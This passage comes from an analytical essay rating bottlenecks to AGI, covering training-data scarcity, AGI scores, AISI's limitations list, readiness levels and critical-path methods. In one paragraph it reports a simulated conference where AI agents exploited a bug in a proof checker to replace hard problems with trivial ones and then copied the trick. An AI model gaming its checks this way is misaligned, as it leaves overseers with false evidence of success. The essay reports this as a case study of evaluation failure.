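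In chess, however, the rules determine who won. Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, argue that most outcomes in the world can't be judged so reliably, and that developers are running out of independent ways to check that text is true rather than running out of text. They consider feedback from events outside the model to be scarce, such as whether a payment cleared or a shipment arrived.

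The mathematical argument concerns long tasks. If the environment responds correctly at each step with probability *δ*, an agent completes a task of *k* steps with probability at most *δᵏ*. For a six-step task, that limit is 53% when each step is 90% reliable and 26% when each is 80% reliable.

The formula assumes that steps fail independently and that the agent never retries. An agent that can detect an error can often try again, so extra compute makes up for some of the unreliability. At a 53% success rate, the agent needs about two attempts per success on average. At 50 steps, the success rate falls to 0.5% and the agent needs about 200. The formula therefore supports Ding and Wang's argument much better for long tasks than for short ones. Ding and Wang work at Alibaba, which runs the kind of commercial marketplace they recommend as a source of feedback. They present their position as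 a hypothesis and describe experiments that could refute it.

The two papers disagree less than their labels suggest. Genewein and colleagues list the difficulty of evaluating advanced AI as a separate bottleneck, and warn that self-improvement could stall unless feedback grows as fast. They describe a simulated conference where AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. If a lack of reliable checking limits generated data, then their evaluation bottleneck includes part of the data shortage.

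People who build training tasks mostly attribute the shortage to limited human expertise. Mechanize's *Sweatshop data is over* calls experts' tacit knowledge the bottleneck to further progress. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds tasks that train models to resist malicious instructions, told Transformer that there are a limited number of top specialists to hire. Both companies sell training tasks and benefit if customers think the tasks are scarce. But a researcher at an AI developer also told Barber and Denain that it was hard to find people to supervise the work.

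Prices suggest a less severe shortage. A typical task costs less than the compute used to train on it. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on training environments, while OpenAI's research compute for 2026 was projected to cost about $19 billion. If tasks were the tightest limit and money could buy more good ones, developers should spend a larger share on them. The low share could also mean that money can't buy quality quickly, as the interviewees say.

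Forethought accepts that producing data better than any human expert's will be harder than collecting what experts already know, but expects this to slow progress without preventing it from accelerating. For example, three successive advances that would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months would take 18, 9 and 4.5 months if each took 50% longer. The total would rise from 21 months to 31.5, but each advance would still be faster than the last. If checking became much harder with each advance, the percentage delay would grow and the acceleration could stop.

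Forethought also expects AI systems to discover ways of learning from far less data. People show that this is possible, since a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Reed doubts that automated researchers would be especially good at finding such methods.

### Rating a constraint that has substitutes

Substitution changes what it means for a constraint to bind. Suppose a developer wants to train a model of fixed size on 800 trillion good tokens. The developer has 300 trillion tokens of human text and enough compute to train on 1,000 trillion. It can generate more data of equal quality, but generating, checking and training on each token takes three times as much compute as training on a token of human text.

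| Situation | Human text | Compute | Good tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| No generated data | 300 | 1,000 | 300 |
| Generated data | 300 | 1,000 | 533 |
| Generated data, 100 more text | 400 | 1,000 | 600 |
| Generated data, 100 more compute | 300 | 1,100 | 567 |

Without generated data, text is the only binding constraint and 70% of the compute is idle. With generated data, the shortfall shrinks from 500 trillion tokens to 267 trillion, so substitution has provided 47% of the relief needed. All the compute is now in use, so more compute would help, but so would more human text, because each token of it frees compute for generating others. The constraint has partly shifted from text to compute, and the fixed-proportions formula no longer applies.

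An analyst who asks only whether developers have run out of text would miss this change. If progress continues, developers may need less text, may have found another way to improve their models, or may be using compute or experts' time in place of text. To tell these apart, an analyst has to compare the resources the whole process uses before and after the substitution and find out which input now limits it.

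How much substitutes help also depends on the kind of data needed. Forethought distinguishes quantity (more of the same), quality (better demonstrations of the same skills) and coverage (knowledge and skills the existing data lacks). Repeating data helps only with quantity. Generated data can improve quality where a reliable check exists. Neither fills a gap in coverage such as a chip engineer's undocumented knowledge. Someone still has to record that knowledge, turn it into tasks or let the model learn it through experience.

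Developers have largely bypassed the need for more human text in mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check. For work that is hard to check, the shortage is now mostly of experts and graders. Text and expert-written tasks therefore need separate ratings, even though both count as training data.

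## Rating the abilities that AI systems lack

Analysts list the abilities an advanced system would need, test how far current systems fall short on each, and judge how hard each shortfall would be to fix. All of this takes judgement because abilities can't be counted in physical units such as gigawatts or wafers, and two lists published in October 2025 have surprisingly little in common.

### The AGI score

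*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches the range and level of cognitive skill of a well-educated adult. It divides that skill into ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which is based on about a century of research into how people's scores on different tests correlate. If people who are good at one memory test are usually good at others, for example, psychologists treat memory as a single ability.

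Each ability is worth 10 points out of 100, split among narrower skills. The definition specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and many of the tasks are adapted from tests for people. Anyone can therefore grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
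| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
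| Visual processing | Choose the flat shape that folds into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Judge whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience. A model's weights normally stay the same after its release, so someone who explains on Monday how to format a balance sheet has to explain it again on Tuesday, unless other software has stored the instruction. Developers partly make up for this with long context windows, which let a model use a lot of text at once. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They consider this one expensive to run and expect it to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

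The total score depends on the choice to weight all ten abilities equally. If memory storage counted for 30 points and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70, GPT-5 would score 44%. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable, and recommend publishing all ten scores because the total can obscure a crippling weakness. It is also unclear whether these are the right ten abilities for an AI system, since the theory describes how abilities vary among people.

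Ratings also depend on how abilities are grouped. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, rates AI from 1 to 5 in nine domains, using indicators it still labels a beta version. It gave "knowledge, learning and memory" a 3, the same as vision and creativity, while noting that AI systems lack real-time learning. The AGI score rates knowledge and memory storage separately, and GPT-5 gets 9 out of 10 for knowledge and 0 for storing new memories. An analyst who saw only the OECD's combined rating would not know that learning was the weak part. The OECD rated metacognition and critical thinking lower, at 2. This domain includes a system's ability to monitor what it understands, for which the AGI score has no separate category.

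GPT-5's 57% is the latest official AGI score. In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only the two models, although AI systems had improved a good deal by then. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026. Those points can't be converted into an AGI score, so they can't be used to update the 57%, which is more than a year out of date.

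### Three grades of advance

A score measures how large a gap is but not how hard it will be to close. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) addresses that difficulty by sorting advances into three grades. Adam Khoja also co-wrote the AGI definition.

- *Business-as-usual research and engineering* improves models step by step.
- A *standard breakthrough* is an advance on the scale of the first reasoning models, which OpenAI released in 2024.
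- A *paradigm shift* reshapes the field, as the pre-trained transformer did. Transformers are the type of neural network behind today's language models.

They conclude that ordinary engineering can probably close every gap except long-term memory storage, which needs a standard breakthrough but probably not a paradigm shift.

Their evidence on visual reasoning is the rise in scores on part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning developed by Apple. GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025, while people average 88.9%. If scores had kept rising by 1.8 points a month, models would have matched people by about June 2026. GPT-5 nevertheless received none of the 2 points for visual reasoning in the AGI score, which suggests that partial progress adds little to the score.

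Khoja and Hiscott also argue that some apparent failures of reasoning are failures of perception. The best models did worse than most people on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test made of visual patterns. When researchers described the same patterns in words, the models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. In another experiment, an engineer enlarged some visual puzzles without changing their logic, and the models' performance dropped sharply.

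If they are right, the ten scores represent fewer than ten separate bottlenecks. GPT-5 lost 6 points for visual processing, 3 for visual working memory and 2 for induction, which means working out a rule from examples. One weakness could therefore explain about 11 of its 43 missing points, slightly more than memory storage does.

The case that ordinary engineering will be enough is weaker for world modelling, the intuitive understanding of how physical things behave. In IntPhys 2, a test from Meta, models watch videos and judge whether the events are physically plausible. The best models did only slightly better than chance. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that this ability may need a more fundamental advance. Khoja and Hiscott reply that general progress tends to improve many abilities at once, but they have no upward trend on this test to support that argument.

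The evidence cited for progress on continual learning is mostly that companies are paying attention to it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had called memory a key missing ability, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had hinted that it would be a feature of GPT-6. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had suggested that a model could update its weights while working through a long context. These remarks make it likely that companies will invest in the problem, but they don't measure progress.

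Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model with an AGI score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A straight line through GPT-4's score in March 2023 and GPT-5's in August 2025 reaches 95% in September 2028, close to his median. However, none of the 30 points gained between the two models came from memory storage. A model with full marks for everything else and nothing for storage would score 90%, so reaching 95% requires at least half of the storage points. The forecast therefore depends heavily on a breakthrough in memory storage, where there is no trend to extend.

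### AISI's list

AISI published its study on 23 October 2025, a day after Khoja and Hiscott's article. Its researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed experts inside and outside AISI, and held a workshop with AISI's research unit. They mostly interviewed people who think scaling up large language models will be enough to reach AGI, because the researchers wanted to examine relatively near-term barriers.

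*Understanding AI Trajectories*, the full report by Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, identifies eight limitations and an indicator of progress for each. AISI's summary describes six of the limitations.

| Limitation | State of AI in 2025 | Proposed signs of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that are hard to verify | Expert-level in parts of mathematics and coding, weaker elsewhere | Wins in competitions that a computer cannot grade, such as essay prizes |
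| Tasks that take people a long time | Behind people on tasks of more than a few hours | Longer tasks completed, in software and in other fields |
| Complex environments | A vending machine run by Anthropic's Claude made no profit | Better results in field tests of this kind |
| Reliability | Confident errors, which can add up over a long task | Better scores on tests of long reasoning and of invented facts |
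| Adaptability | No natural way to learn on the job | Practical use of methods that let models change their own weights |
| Original insight | AI-written papers mostly recycled ideas or pursued uninteresting ones | More AI hypotheses confirmed, AI-written papers in leading journals |

The choice of experts probably affected the list. People who expect scaling to suffice are likely to name weaknesses that have been shrinking as models grow. Those who doubt it often name other problems, such as the number of examples a model needs to learn something, or its poor handling of situations unlike its training data. AISI warns that its study does not represent the full range of expert opinion, so agreement among the interviewees that scaling can overcome a limitation is weak evidence that it can.

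AISI's list overlaps with the AGI score mainly on continual learning and invented facts. None of AISI's six limitations concerns sight or hearing, which account for a fifth of the AGI score. Most of AISI's interviewees considered the lack of original insight a major shortcoming, but original insight is not one of the ten abilities in the AGI score. The two studies have different aims. Hendrycks and colleagues compare an AI's mind with an adult's, and say that their score does not directly predict automation. AISI asks what AI would need to automate most cognitive labour, much of which requires skills that most well-educated adults lack.

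### Original insight

The lack of original insight may be the limitation that has changed most since AISI's study. In April 2026, Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* still listed novel research among the important skills at which AI was weaker than human experts, but within months that assessment was out of date for mathematics.

In September 2026, within days of releasing its model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a more capable internal model produced the proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and verify it.

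The result is evidence that AI can produce the ideas needed to solve very hard problems. But mathematicians had already posed this problem and judged it important. AISI criticized AI-written papers partly for their choice of questions, which solving a famous problem doesn't test. A computer can also check a formal proof, whereas a hypothesis in biology may need years of experiments. An up-to-date rating would therefore treat original insight as at least two abilities. AI has made great progress on well-posed mathematical problems, but there is much less evidence about whether it can choose worthwhile questions or work in fields where results are slow to check. Its ability to do AI research also needs separate evidence.

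The AGI score could hardly have reflected the change, because GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025. The scale ends at the level of a well-educated adult, so an AI could solve a famous open problem without gaining a point. AISI listed the right ability, but one of its proposed signs, publication in leading journals, would have come late, because journals can take more than a year to publish a proof that a computer can check much sooner.

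AGI Society points out that it also matters which system did the work. An analyst should count both models' work when rating what OpenAI can do, but only Astra's own part when rating Astra.

Assessments of reasoning went out of date just as quickly. In April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* rated frontier models well below expert level on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2 and on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. Five months later, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's Tier 4, and ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, listed GPT-6 at 95% on ARC-AGI-2.

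### Continual learning

Astra can learn a great deal during a single task. ARC-AGI-3 places a model in an unfamiliar interactive environment without instructions, and the model has to work out the goal and rules by trying things. Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

However, its overall score depended on the software around it. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's own software and 99.9% with OpenAI's. OpenAI's software preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, while ARC Prize's does not. It also compresses earlier context, so the model can continue from what it has already discovered.

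Those 37 points came from better record-keeping during a task, with no lasting change to the model. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, describes the same limit. Astra invents its own notation for an unfamiliar environment more efficiently than the median person. But where a person would normally keep a useful shorthand, Astra discards the notation afterwards and cannot build on it in the next task.

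Developers have thus bypassed part of the gap, much as they bypassed part of the shortage of human text. How well the workaround works depends on how much a model has to remember. A record of a few hours' work may fit into the context window. After several months on a job, the model would have to rely on summaries and stored notes, which often garble information or leave out what matters, according to *Current Limitations of LLMs*. The same post notes that very long contexts cost more and that models recall facts from them less accurately.

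AISI proposed that a more direct sign of progress would be models adapting their own weights to new knowledge in real applications, not only in laboratory demonstrations. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are not evidence of that. They don't change Khoja and Hiscott's grade, because better workarounds have made the gap less limiting but nobody has shown the breakthrough that the two thought it needed.

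### Long tasks and reliability

AISI based its assessment of long tasks on research by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities by how long the tasks AI can complete would take people. For software tasks, that length had been doubling about every seven months. If that trend continued, AI would be able to complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability by 2030.

Progress since then has been at least as fast. Huxiu reports that GPT-6 can work independently for 12 hours at 50% reliability. If that figure is comparable with METR's, models need 3.8 more doublings to reach a working month of 167 hours. At seven months per doubling, that would happen in late 2028. The pace may be increasing. In AISI's tests of hacking skills, the length of tasks that models can complete alone has been doubling every few months, and recent models have exceeded the earlier trend.

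The same model manages only 70 minutes at 80% reliability. The length of task a model can complete therefore depends on how often it is allowed to fail, so long tasks and reliability are less separate than they appear in AISI's list.

AISI's explanation is that small errors accumulate over many steps. The two figures allow a rough test of this. Suppose that every extra minute carries the same risk of a fatal error. A 50% chance of success over 12 hours would then mean an 80% chance over

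12 × log(0.8) ÷ log(0.5) ≈ 3.9 hours

The reported figure is less than a third of that. Accumulating errors are probably only part of the problem. Astra also seems to fail some fairly short tasks because it lacks a skill or misunderstands what the task requires, and checking each step for slips would not fix those failures. The calculation assumes that tasks differ only in length, which is rarely true, but the gap between the two figures is large.

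Even an 80% success rate is far too low for many uses. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that existing techniques reduce failure rates, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require. Khoja and Hiscott had graded invented facts, one source of failures, as a problem for ordinary engineering to solve. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30% of questions, while Anthropic's models made things up far less often. This difference between companies is good evidence that known methods can reduce the problem, but not that they can reduce it to one error in ten thousand.

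Tests of professional work show both rapid gains and frequent failures. Agents' Last Exam tests AI agents on long tasks from real occupations, using a virtual computer. When it launched, GPT-5.5 had the best pass rate, 24.0%, according to VentureBeat's *Surprise upset* (June 2026). By September, Astra had reached 59.3%. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to everyday office procedures. 吴 (2026) concludes in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* that Astra can match or surpass people where the rules are clear and someone can check the answer, but often fails when a process is long and its goal is vague.

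Even Agents' Last Exam may overstate AI's abilities in this respect, because a program does more than 90% of the grading. It measures performance on long tasks much better than on hard-to-verify tasks, which AISI lists as a separate limitation.

Field tests avoid that problem but are hard to interpret. Huxiu describes an AI system that ran a San Francisco shop by itself and lost $62,000 in the shop's first four months. The system fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave with little scrutiny. These mistakes resemble the poor judgement that AISI expected in complex environments. But many new shops lose money, and nobody ran an identical one with a human manager for comparison.

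### When a better score means a smaller gap

If an ability has really improved, the gain should appear on new tests of that ability. This is easy to check with ARC-AGI, because ARC Prize has tested the same models on successive versions. The second version consists of visual puzzles, and the third requires a model to explore.

| Model (2026) | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 95.0% | 99.95% |
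| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.2% | 35.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 72.9% | 3.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 61.4% | 10.1% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash beat Claude Sonnet 5.5 on ARC-AGI-2 but scored less than half as much as Sonnet on ARC-AGI-3. ARC-AGI-2 scores were therefore a good guide to how well some models handled unfamiliar problems but badly misleading for others. ARC-AGI-3 may require additional skills, such as deciding what to try next, in which case ARC-AGI-2 tested only part of the ability people thought it measured.

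Familiarity with the questions can also inflate a score. Hendrycks and colleagues note that companies sometimes train models on material very similar to a test, and recommend rephrasing the questions or using new ones. Open mathematical problems guard against this particularly well, since no one had a solution for a model to memorise. This is one reason the evidence on mathematical insight is stronger than the evidence on office work.

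A test may also omit much of the work it is supposed to represent. *Remote Labor Index* (2025), which measures how many freelance projects AI can complete, warns that a system might score perfectly and still do worse than people on types of work the index leaves out. ARC Prize likewise says that a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is not proof of AGI.

A low score can also make a model seem to lack an ability it has. A model that fails a visual puzzle but solves it when someone describes it in words has the reasoning that the puzzle was meant to test. An analyst who rated reasoning as the bottleneck would look for relief from better reasoning when the model needs better vision.

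Whether to count help from other software depends on the target. An employer who wants work done buys the whole system, so Astra's 99.9% is the more relevant figure if the software performs as well on real work. The 62.7% is more relevant to whether the model itself has human-like memory. A reliable system of notes that let an AI do a job for a year would remove the bottleneck under AISI's target, even if the model's weights never changed, but under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition it could be one more capability contortion.

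## Importance for the main path and technical maturity

A constraint's path importance is how much the target's date or level would change if the constraint eased. An analyst can't infer this from the constraint's technical maturity, because both mature and immature technologies can have high or low path importance. For example, continual learning barely exists outside laboratories, and some of the experts AISI interviewed think AGI is impossible without it. Gas turbines have powered cities for decades, but a shortage of them can still delay a data centre by years.

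| Example | Target | Maturity | Path importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines | A data centre with its own power plant | High | High, if they arrive last |
| The building | The same data centre | High | None, if it is ready years before the turbines |
| Continual learning | AI that can do most cognitive work | Low | High, if notes and long contexts can't replace it |
| Chips modelled on brain cells | A larger training run for today's kind of model | Low | None, because the run uses ordinary AI chips |

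The brain-like chips come from Genewein and colleagues, who mention them only as something that a new kind of AI might use.

### Technology readiness levels

The usual measure of maturity is NASA's scale of technology readiness levels. NASA researcher Stan Sadin conceived the first version, with seven levels, in 1974, and the agency adopted a nine-level version in the 1990s. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* gives each level an exit criterion, ranging from a peer-reviewed paper at level 1 to documented results from an actual mission at level 9.

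Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, combine several AI adaptations of the scale. The original scale suits AI poorly because a system that works in the laboratory may perform worse in use, when the data differ from its training data.

| Level | NASA's scale | Version for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers report basic principles | An idea without experiments |
| 2 | Someone identifies a practical use | First experiments on toy or synthetic data |
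| 3 | Experiments support the concept | Tests on public benchmarks or simulated data |
| 4 | The main parts work in a laboratory | Model, data pipeline and interfaces work together |
| 5 | The parts work in realistic conditions | The system works on real data from the intended use |
| 6 | A prototype works in realistic conditions | It works within a larger workflow, in front of outsiders |
| 7 | A prototype works in actual operating conditions | A pilot or trial runs on live data |
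| 8 | The finished system passes its tests | It meets every requirement, including legal certification |
| 9 | The system succeeds in actual missions | It stays in use, and its operators monitor it for decline |

The level depends on where a system has worked, regardless of its scores. A model with record benchmark results and no other evidence is at level 3, and it can't reach level 5 until someone tests it on real data from its intended use. Vasquez and colleagues chose this rule because a written description in any field usually shows where a system has worked, and because the setting indicates how much risk remains in turning a demonstration into a dependable product. Unresolved problems, such as doubts about whether a developer may legally use its data, also cap the level. Vasquez and colleagues cite case studies in which commercially mature systems, at level 9 on the ordinary scale,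 fell as low as level 1 once the assessors considered risks specific to AI.

A readiness level means little until the analyst specifies how broad the task is. For example, "continual learning" could refer to capabilities at different levels. Chatbots that store a user's preferences are already sold as products. Methods that let a model adjust its own weights to new knowledge were laboratory demonstrations in 2025, at about level 3 or 4. A model that learns a whole profession on the job would rate lower still.

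*Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (2021) gives a system with many parts the lowest level of any part. This is sensible for judging whether the system is ready to use, but it can misidentify the bottleneck. Suppose a data centre needs an experimental cooling system at level 6, which will be ready in a year, and turbines at level 9, which will arrive in five years. The cooling system has the lower level, but the data centre can't open until the turbines arrive.

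### Critical-path scheduling

Engineers have a standard way to find the part of a project that determines its finishing date. Kelley and Walker (1959), in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, described the method, which grew out of a study of engineering projects at the chemical company du Pont. A planner lists every job, its duration and the jobs that must come first. Waiting for a delivery counts as a job. The planner then works forward through the list:

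earliest start of a job = latest finish among the jobs that must come before it

Working backward from the project's end gives the latest time each job can finish without delaying the project. A job's *total float* is the time available for it minus the time it takes, which is its slack in years. A job with no float is *critical*, and any delay to it delays the project by the same amount. An unbroken chain of critical jobs from start to end is a *critical path*.

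Suppose a data centre needs turbines that take five years to arrive, chips that take three and a building that takes two. All three can proceed at the same time, so the project takes five years. The turbines have no float, the chips have two years and the building has three. The owner also hears of a promising optical chip, which calculates with light, but the plans don't use it.

| Change | Turbines | Chips | Building | Project | Years saved |
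|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 | – |
| Turbines arrive 3 years sooner | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Chips arrive 1 year sooner | 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Both of these | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Someone perfects the optical chip | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Cutting the wait for turbines by three years brings the project's opening forward by only two, because the project then has to wait for chips. The third year's cut helps only if the chips also come sooner. A statement of a constraint's importance for the path should therefore include how far the constraint eases.

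The optical chip could become important if it changed the owner's plan. If it were available in four years and used so little electricity that an existing grid connection was enough, the owner could do without turbines and open a year early. The chip's path importance would then be one year, even though nobody has built a working version yet.

Kelley and Walker also gave each job a normal duration, at which it costs least, and a *crash duration*, the shortest possible at any price. If no supplier can deliver turbines in less than four years, the owner can buy at most one year of relief, although the turbines delay the project by two.

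The method is harder to apply when nobody knows how long a job will take, as is usual in research. Kelley and Walker found no satisfactory measure of how critical a job is in that case, and called the difficulty partly philosophical. A simple substitute is to calculate the average time saved. Suppose the turbines take either three or seven years and the chips either two or four, with all four combinations equally likely.

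| Turbines | Chips | Project |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 2 | 7 |
| 7 | 4 | 7 |

The average is now 5.25 years, longer than before, although the average wait for each part is the same. Getting the turbines a year sooner saves 0.75 years on average, and getting the chips a year sooner saves 0.25. With fixed durations, faster chips saved nothing. Constraints that would otherwise not matter have some importance under uncertainty, because any of them might be the last to be resolved.

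The method also assumes that each job finishes completely before the next begins. Developers often open large data centres in stages, so a planner would need to split "turbines" into the first delivery, which might come early, and later deliveries.

### Reverse salients

The historian Thomas Hughes studied a similar problem in technologies that keep changing. In *Networks of Power*, his 1983 history of electrification, he used the term *reverse salient* for a part that lags behind and holds back a whole system. The term comes from warfare, where it means a section of an advancing army that has fallen behind the rest of the front (strategy+business).

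*From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (Hughes, 1991) gives the ship's compass as one example of a component that became inadequate because of improvements elsewhere. Magnetic compasses had worked well on wooden ships, but from the mid-nineteenth century shipbuilders switched to iron hulls and later added electric motors, both of which disturbed the compass. Better guns could also hit targets farther away, which made errors in the compass reading more serious. Elmer Sperry and other inventors concentrated on the problem, and by the eve of the First World War they had introduced the gyrocompass, which relies on the earth's rotation instead of magnetism.

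On NASA's scale, the magnetic compass would have had the top rating, level 9, for a wooden ship. That level requires success in actual operating conditions, so a careful analyst would have rated the compass again for an iron ship. The new rating still would not have reflected the guns' longer range, which made the compass more important without changing how well it worked.

A reverse salient can also be an institution. *Bibliometric study of the reverse salient concept* (Dedehayir, 2009) cites research on mobile music in Japan and Korea that identified the bodies managing music copyright as the reverse salient. Readiness levels don't describe a copyright agency or the backlog of studies that delays grid connections for data centres.

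In *Dynamics of reverse salience as technological performance gap*, Dedehayir and Mäkinen (2008) tried to measure the lag directly by comparing personal-computer games with the processors available between 1996 and 2006. The games trailed by as much as 2,300 megahertz of processor speed, and they fell further behind graphics processors over time. A maturity score would not have revealed this lag, because the games were finished products on sale. The size of the lag doesn't measure importance for the main path either. Game makers may have wanted customers with older computers, in which case closing the gap would have gained them little.

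Sometimes engineers can remove a reverse salient only by replacing the system. Thomas Edison's direct-current networks could not distribute low-voltage electricity cheaply over long distances. According to Dedehayir, Edison tried a three-wire design, storage batteries and different arrangements of generators. These helped, but alternating current solved the problem. An analyst in the 1880s who assumed that direct current was the main path would have rated cheaper low-voltage distribution as very important. That rating would have been right only until the main path changed to alternating current.

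### Averages and the weakest ability

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with full marks for nine abilities and zero for memory storage would have an AGI score of 90% but be severely limited by a form of amnesia. They compare a mind to an engine, whose power depends on its weakest parts.

Suppose an employer has 100 jobs for the system. Thirty are short, and seventy require it to learn from weeks of experience.

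| Measure | No workaround | Notes that work for half the long jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the ten abilities | 90% | 90% |
| Lowest ability | 0% | 0% |
| Jobs completed | 30 | 65 |

The average is far too high in both cases, and the lowest score is too low. The number of jobs completed also measures the benefit of better memory, which would add seventy jobs without the notes and thirty-five with them. The notes therefore halve memory's importance for the main path. Improving the other nine abilities would add no jobs, since they already have full marks.

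Genewein and colleagues expect workarounds to help a great deal. A group of AI systems could divide a task too large for any one system's context window. The systems could also save their notes, software tools and proofs for others to reuse, a practice some people already call continual learning in a broad sense. Human knowledge accumulates in much the same way, through textbooks and tools as well as individual memories.

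Hendrycks and colleagues are more sceptical, and think that connecting a model to a search tool, as developers often do, hides its lack of a memory that grows with experience, even though it makes up for the model's unreliable recall of what it learned in training. They warn that people who mistake such workarounds for real breadth will misjudge when AGI will arrive. Groups of models also have limits. Genewein and colleagues say that today's groups often gain from working in parallel rather than from specialising, and copies of one model share its weaknesses.

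Tests on increasingly long jobs could help settle this. If a system with notes does as well on a month's work as on a day's, the missing ability no longer holds it back much. If its success rate falls steeply as its notes pile up, while people's does not, the ability is still a bottleneck.

### How importance changes with the path

Genewein and colleagues describe four paths from AGI to artificial superintelligence, by which they mean AI more capable than large organisations of people.

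- *Scaling* uses more compute and data to train larger models. Nobody knows how far the gains in ability will keep up.
- A *paradigm shift* replaces today's methods, for example with a new type of model or way of training. It is the hardest path to forecast.
- *Groups* of AI systems achieve together what no single system could. Researchers understand poorly how abilities emerge from such groups.
- *Recursive improvement* means that AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. The process could accelerate dramatically or soon run out.

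Developers can pursue all four at once, and progress on one may help the others. Genewein and colleagues compare only some of their seven bottlenecks across paths, so the table extends their reasoning to the rest. It covers three paths that analysts often treat as the main one.

| Bottleneck | Larger training runs | Automated AI research | New paradigm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of data | Slows progress, but compute can generate more | Smaller if AI finds ways to learn from less | Could nearly disappear |
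| Cost, chips and energy | Possibly a major bottleneck | Possibly marginal | Possibly marginal |
| Limits of today's neural networks | Could stop progress | Could stop progress unless AI helps find a successor | Overcome if the shift succeeds |
| Research gets harder | Less important | Important unless AI raises research output faster | Important |
| Inability to form new concepts | Could limit each system | Could tie progress to physical experiments | A new way of learning may be the remedy |
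| Lack of good evaluation | Makes progress hard to measure | Could stall improvement | Depends on the new method |
| Deliberate slowdown | Important if rules target large runs | Less affected by such rules | Less affected by such rules |

The starting point affects these ratings. On the difficulty of research, Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that sustaining Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. They expect effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more and better hardware, to grow about tenfold a year. At that rate, the number of AI researchers that developers could run would grow 18-fold in

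log(18) ÷ log(10) ≈ 1.3 years

They conclude that research getting harder may slow progress only slightly. But this assumes that AI systems can already do a researcher's job, which is reasonable for progress beyond AGI. If the target is AGI itself, such systems may be part of what still has to be built. Even capable AI researchers would have to wait for experiments.

The inability to form new concepts is the most speculative entry. Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but text that contains only the science known before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could derive general relativity. If that is right, AI would have to develop new concepts from raw observations and test them in the physical world, and even very fast automated researchers would have to wait for chemical reactions and living organisms. AI's recent proofs of open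 mathematical problems don't refute the argument, because people had already supplied most of the concepts. But nobody has run the experiment, so the argument rests mainly on intuition.

The importance of a missing ability also depends on the path. AISI gives two reasons why a lack of original insight could be a significant barrier to AGI: much human work benefits from insight, and some experts think AI that assists with or automates AI research is one of the most likely routes to AGI. The second reason matters little to someone who expects larger training runs to be enough to reach AGI.

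Continual learning is harder to rate because its importance depends on how the main path is defined. Genewein and colleagues treat it as an extension of today's methods rather than a paradigm shift, and consider some such extensions necessary for AGI. An analyst who defines the main path as "scaling" should specify whether that includes new methods of this kind or only larger versions of existing models. Under the narrow definition, perfecting continual learning would have no importance for the path, which doesn't use it.

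### Rating a constraint when the path is disputed

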